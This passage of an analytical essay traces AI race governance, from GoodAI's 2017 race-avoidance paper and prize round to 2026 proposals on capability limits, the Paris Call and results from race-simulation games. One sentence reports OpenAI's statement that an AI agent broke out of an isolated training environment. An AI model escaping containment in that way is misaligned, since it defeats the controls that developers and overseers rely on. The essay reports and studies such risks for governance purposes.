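Developers have since begun to discuss cooperating on a much higher-stakes matter, the capability of their best models. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but a laboratory would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each one. They also defend competition in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, crediting it with driving progress and helping to prevent a concentration of power.

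Their case for shared rules is close to the concern in the 2017 paper. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that, according to OpenAI, cautious laboratories would be left behind without such rules. OpenAI says it suspended work on its strongest models in September after an AI agent broke out of an isolated training environment, and that the suspension had "a real competitive cost". But Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

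OpenAI suggests perplexity as the yardstick. It measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. A model with a perplexity of 10 does about as well, on average, as a guess among ten equally likely continuations. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had already published the scores of its models. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as accepting that this gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but he thought the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this concern.

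Outsiders did learn something important about OpenAI's position. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the logarithm of perplexity had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since February 2026. The race models are about this kind of information. A rival that sees a large gap may compete less, while one that learns it is nearly level may feel more pressure to cut corners.

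On 4 December, Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the rival company Anthropic, responded by releasing its equivalent curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offering to collaborate on shared measures. He wants to prevent AI systems from improving themselves repeatedly without human oversight. But he doubts that perplexity is a good basis for a limit, because it measures only the first stage of training and not the reinforcement learning that follows, in which a model learns skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems.

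This is a large omission. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same perplexity but capability scores of 127 and 149. A limit on perplexity alone could therefore push laboratories to get more capability from reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and they would continue the race without breaking the agreement.

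Verification has made some progress since 2017. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the company's plan to give evaluators from several outside organisations about as much access as its internal risk teams have, so that they can verify safety practices and report incidents. This would be far more informative than a promise, but the plan covers only Anthropic, and no rival has to accept the same scrutiny.

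The closest match to the 2017 proposals is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration agreed on 9 November at a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. Its signatories promise to develop a common framework for evaluating advanced models and to publish the non-sensitive results in a shared repository. Developers also promise to build ways to shut down their models and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

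Like the alliances that Afanasjeva and colleagues imagined, the Paris Call accepts newcomers. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies and is open to new endorsements. By the next day, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine countries, with Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom added, but only nine companies, with the Japanese developer Sakana AI removed. The Dutch copy and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) also include "verification", which the 2017 paper neglected, among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian copy leaves it out.

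Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the declaration has no shared risk limits and that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that it lacks enforcement power. The US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussions, but the United States didn't sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. The declaration sets no consequences for staying out.

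## What came of the paper, and who took it up?

GoodAI and the AI Roadmap Institute held a second workshop on 13 October 2017, in the Tokyo office of Araya, a Japanese AI company. Fourteen people took part, more than twice as many as in Prague, and five of them worked at Japanese institutions. Only Afanasjeva and Ó hÉigeartaigh attended both meetings.

### From avoiding a race to guiding one

In their report on the workshop, Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership changed the aim from avoiding a race to trying to "guide, manage or mitigate the pitfalls". They kept "AI Race Avoidance" in their title for the time being but expected to rename the prize round, which became "Solving the AI Race".

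The participants had asked whether a race was bad at all. Competition can make people focus and bring out the best solutions, whereas a compromise can be so diluted that it achieves nothing. This argument is good for ordinary products, because customers can replace a bad one, but weaker for AGI, because the fear in Prague was that the first system might cause a disaster.

Rosa and colleagues also warned that a select few might keep the technology's benefits for themselves, a danger the Prague paper had left out. This could happen even if nobody neglected safety, since a careful developer with a long lead could build a safe AGI and share it with no one. A promise to share could also make developers more careful. Rosa and colleagues wrote that it needs to be "okay to come second". That would reduce what Armstrong and colleagues called enmity, and so the temptation to cut corners.

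They were less sure than the Prague authors that the winner would take everything. They now gave two examples of how the race could go: one developer could gain a monopoly, or several could advance at about the same pace, as the Soviet Union and the United States did in early space exploration. Their working assumption was that the race of 2017 was for talent and for gradually better narrow AI, and that a widely recognised winner-takes-all race might begin in about 15 years, around 2032. They didn't explain where the figure came from, and they listed three ways the assumption could be wrong. For example, a limit on the resources that support intelligence might stop anyone from taking everything.

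Their view of regulation was also more balanced. They still feared that it would go too far, comparing this to a total ban on alcohol, which can drive drinking into illegal places. But they added that well-designed rules can reduce the worst harms.

### The prize round

The competition ran from 18 January to 18 May 2018, according to GoodAI's *Round results*. It drew 59 entries and 194 registrations from 41 countries. The technical round a year earlier had attracted more than twice as many people but only 13 entries, probably because writing an essay is easier than building a learning agent.

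GoodAI passed an anonymous shortlist to five judges: Rosa, the academics Virginia Dignum and Roman Yampolskiy, Danit Gal, who had been at the Tokyo workshop, and Rodolfo Rosini, a partner at the investment firm Zeroth.ai. They gave each entry a score from 0 to 3 on five criteria:

- **Impact:** how much it could improve the chances of a good future for humanity.
- **Feasibility:** how practical it would be.
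- **Acceptance:** how likely the actors in the race were to agree to it.
- **Integrity:** how ethical it was.
- **Novelty:** whether anyone had suggested it before.

Rosa (2018), in *Solving the AI Race finalists*, announced six prizes worth $15,000 in total. Three entries won $3,000 each. Kesavan Athimoolam, a freelancer who was trying to build an AGI, wrote one of them. The others were a classification of solutions to the AI safety problem, by Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger, and a theory of international coordination by Ehrik Aldana. The $2,000 prizes went to Gordon Worley, to the business consultant David Klimek, and to Morris Stuttard and Anastasia Slabukho, who proposed a guild of AI engineers. (GoodAI's results page also lists Klimek among the top three, but this must be a mistake, because the biography there is Denkenberger's.)

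The judges decided that no entry was a complete solution. Rosa wrote that the next round would probably focus on measurable targets and test how robust the solutions were, but GoodAI's results page lists no third round. GoodAI published its roadmap about the imaginary company C1 that September.

Afanasjeva and colleagues had also planned for industry leaders to judge the ten best entries and award a separate prize. This probably didn't happen, since neither GoodAI nor Rosa mentioned it when announcing the results, and a single panel awarded all six prizes. Rosa and Rosini were the only people from business on that panel. Its score for acceptance was a poor substitute for asking companies what they would agree to, because it recorded only the panel's guess.

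### Gordon Worley's proposal

Worley's entry dealt with inspections and penalties, which the Prague authors had not developed. *Avoiding AGI races through self-regulation*, a version of the entry posted in October 2018, proposed a self-regulatory organisation for AGI. This is a voluntary body that members of an industry set up to police themselves, as the American Bar Association does for lawyers. Such bodies usually offer benefits to those who take part and shun those who don't.

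Worley used a simple game to work out how strong the organisation would have to be. Two companies each spend $1 trillion on developing AGI, for a market worth $4 trillion. If one wins, it makes a profit of $3 trillion and the other loses its $1 trillion. If they tie, each makes $1 trillion.

Suppose they agree to finish together so that both have time for safety. A company that secretly races against a cooperative rival makes $3 trillion instead of $1 trillion. If the rival is also secretly racing, a company makes $1 trillion on average by racing, since it has an even chance of winning, and loses $1 trillion by cooperating. Racing is therefore worth $2 trillion more whatever the rival does, so the organisation would need penalties of more than $2 trillion to prevent it.

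That figure assumes the organisation catches every cheat. If it caught only half, the penalty would have to be more than $4 trillion, the value of the whole market, and no company could easily pay that.

Worley suggested combining inspections, contractual fines, public criticism, shared discoveries and the forced shutdown of any AGI that a company builds without cooperating. Shutdown looks like the strongest of these, because it works even on a company that can't pay a fine. A company that races and then has to shut down its AGI earns nothing and loses its $1 trillion. Racing against a cooperative rival stops being worthwhile once shutdown is more likely than not.

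However, a voluntary organisation has no power to shut down a company's AGI, and a company that plans to race doesn't have to join. Worley accepted that some measures might need government help. Since armed forces might also be racing, the organisation might have to work with a body such as the United Nations. The organisation could also do harm by keeping qualified researchers out of the field, or by making people think more was being done about safety than really was.

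### Afanasjeva and the Foresight Institute

In 2018, Afanasjeva took part remotely in a meeting on AGI and the great powers held by the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes the safe development of powerful technologies. She and nine others wrote the resulting white paper. Her name comes second, but the names after the lead author, Allison Duettmann, are in alphabetical order, so her position doesn't indicate a larger share of the work.

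Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues, in *Artificial General Intelligence*, repeated the Prague advice to begin with low-stakes cooperation. They also noted that people usually follow social norms when little is at stake, but called relying on this "not satisfactory in the case of AGI", because the stakes are high and there may be no chance to learn from mistakes.

They thought an AGI race might be harder to manage than the races to build nuclear weapons and to reach space. AGI could bring large profits, so private companies have a stronger reason to pursue it than they had to pursue nuclear weapons. Small groups might be able to build it, which would give them less reason to join an alliance. Satellites can watch a rocket site or a nuclear plant, but a dangerous AI project is hard to tell from a harmless one.

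It now looks less likely that small groups could build AGI. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) cited the enormous computing needs of the leading models as one reason so few companies and states can steer AI development. If AGI also needs very large data centres, the main projects should be easier to find than Duettmann and colleagues feared, although inspectors would still have to work out what the computers were doing.

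### Who cited the paper?

Duettmann and colleagues referred readers to "Avoiding the Precipice" for an explanation of a GoodAI diagram of actors' incentives. Since Afanasjeva was a co-author, the reference is weak evidence that the paper had reached anyone new.

The paper has few independent citations. *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, by John-Clark Levin and Matthijs Maas, cites it once, as one of several sources for the point that a race to AGI has serious implications for safety. The same sentence cites the Tokyo report and the Foresight white paper. Maas had attended the Foresight meeting and may have learned of the Prague paper there.

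Han and colleagues cited the Tokyo report but not the Prague paper. They used the report to support their statement that an AI race had begun, and their model doesn't depend on it. They seem to have read it closely, because they described AGI as able to perform "a broad set of intellectual tasks while continuously improving itself", which is almost identical to the report's wording. Worley won a prize in the competition announced in the Prague paper, but cited neither that paper nor the Tokyo report in the October version of the proposal.

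The Prague paper seems to have attracted no published reviews or detailed criticism. Even the Tokyo report drew little response. The only comment under Rosa's announcement of that report came from an independent AI scholar, who called avoiding a race "a good thing" but was "trying to accelerate the progress of AI".

### Can talk of a race help to start one?

A serious objection to the Prague paper's approach follows from the work of one of its own authors. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) considered the risks of describing AI development as a race, as well as the risks of a real one, and explored other descriptions that might encourage cooperation. It shared the best paper award at a conference on AI and ethics. Stephen Cave had been at the Tokyo workshop, and the paper is dated only a month later. But both authors worked at Cambridge, so they didn't need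 the workshop to bring them together.

A developer that wrongly believes its rivals are rushing may start to rush too, which gives them a real reason to do the same. "Avoiding the Precipice" risked encouraging this by telling developers that being first would be decisive. Its authors hoped that readers would respond by cooperating, but a reader who believed this could just as well decide to try to win. People who want developers to cooperate should therefore be careful about telling them that the winner will take everything.

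Rosa and colleagues worried about public discussion for a different reason, which was that frightening media coverage might lead to excessive regulation. They defended talking openly about the race, arguing that silence would achieve nothing if it was already taking place. That is reasonable if there is a race, but it doesn't address the possibility that talking about a race could start one. Duettmann and colleagues did consider the effect of language. They credited Cave with the idea that presenting AI as a shared project could improve cooperation, but thought it might not overcome strong incentives to compete.

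Ó hÉigeartaigh has since made the stronger claim, quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), that the story of China racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article based on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, gives some of the evidence. In 2017, Sam Altman reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later decided that this was just a sales pitch. China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national plan for AI, doesn't mention AGI and focuses on spreading AI through the economy.

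However, Transformer acknowledges that the heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, have said they want to build AGI. A secret government project also wouldn't appear in a published plan.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's later argument doesn't contradict the Prague paper's main concern about competition among developers, because American companies could neglect safety to beat one another even if China wasn't racing. But the idea that the first country to reach AGI will gain lasting dominance is close to the Prague claim about first-mover advantage. The Prague authors had hoped that talk of a race would promote safety. American companies have instead used the race with China to argue against safety rules. In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a Californian bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI".

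Part of the Tokyo forecast for 2032 has also come true early. Transformer reports that many of the most influential people in Silicon Valley and Washington treat the race with China as a fact, although people still dispute whether the winner would take everything. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that even a false belief in a race could become true, because China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold. In a collection of essays from Cambridge, Bennett School (2026) likewise argues that reducing the international politics of AI to a race can hide the political and economic conditions that shape the technology.

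### Forty-three simulated races

Shahar Avin, who was also at the Tokyo workshop, studies AI races by asking people to act them out. In 2017 Avin was adding superintelligence to the computer game *Civilization 5*. Avin and two colleagues also tried out a role-playing exercise that July, three months before the workshop, so it can't have originated there. The exercise developed into *Intelligence Rising*, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues reported on 43 games of it played between September 2020 and July 2024.

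Players form four teams: two states, usually the United States and China, and two technology companies. On each turn, every team picks up to two policy actions and decides how to divide its research effort, without knowing what the others have chosen. Teams can keep some of their decisions secret. The most advanced technology in the game is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. If a team develops it, a roll of the dice usually decides whether it is safe.

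Companies generally raced each other, and often stressed safety to governments while giving it low priority. Teams spied on one another and secretly broke agreements. They usually split into national blocs, and the losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system. Good outcomes almost always required rivals to coordinate, but most cooperation happened only because a government stepped in, for example by nationalising a company.

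Several teams often reached the most advanced AI at the same time. Rosa and colleagues had hoped for a future in which more than one actor could survive and use AI, but having several winners doesn't make this game safer, because each system gets its own roll of the dice and one unsafe system is enough for a bad ending. If each system had an 80% chance of being safe, for example, the chance that all were safe would be 64% with two systems and 51% with three.

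Some of these results come from the game's rules, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. Each team also had its own conditions for victory. The three people who ran the game had created it, and they relied partly on memory because they had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 sessions. They acknowledge these limits.

It is still striking that the players found it hard to cooperate, because they could propose any agreement they liked and many already worked on AI or were training to. If people who know the dangers of a race rarely cooperate in a game without government pressure, real companies may not either, which is a problem for the voluntary approach proposed in Prague.
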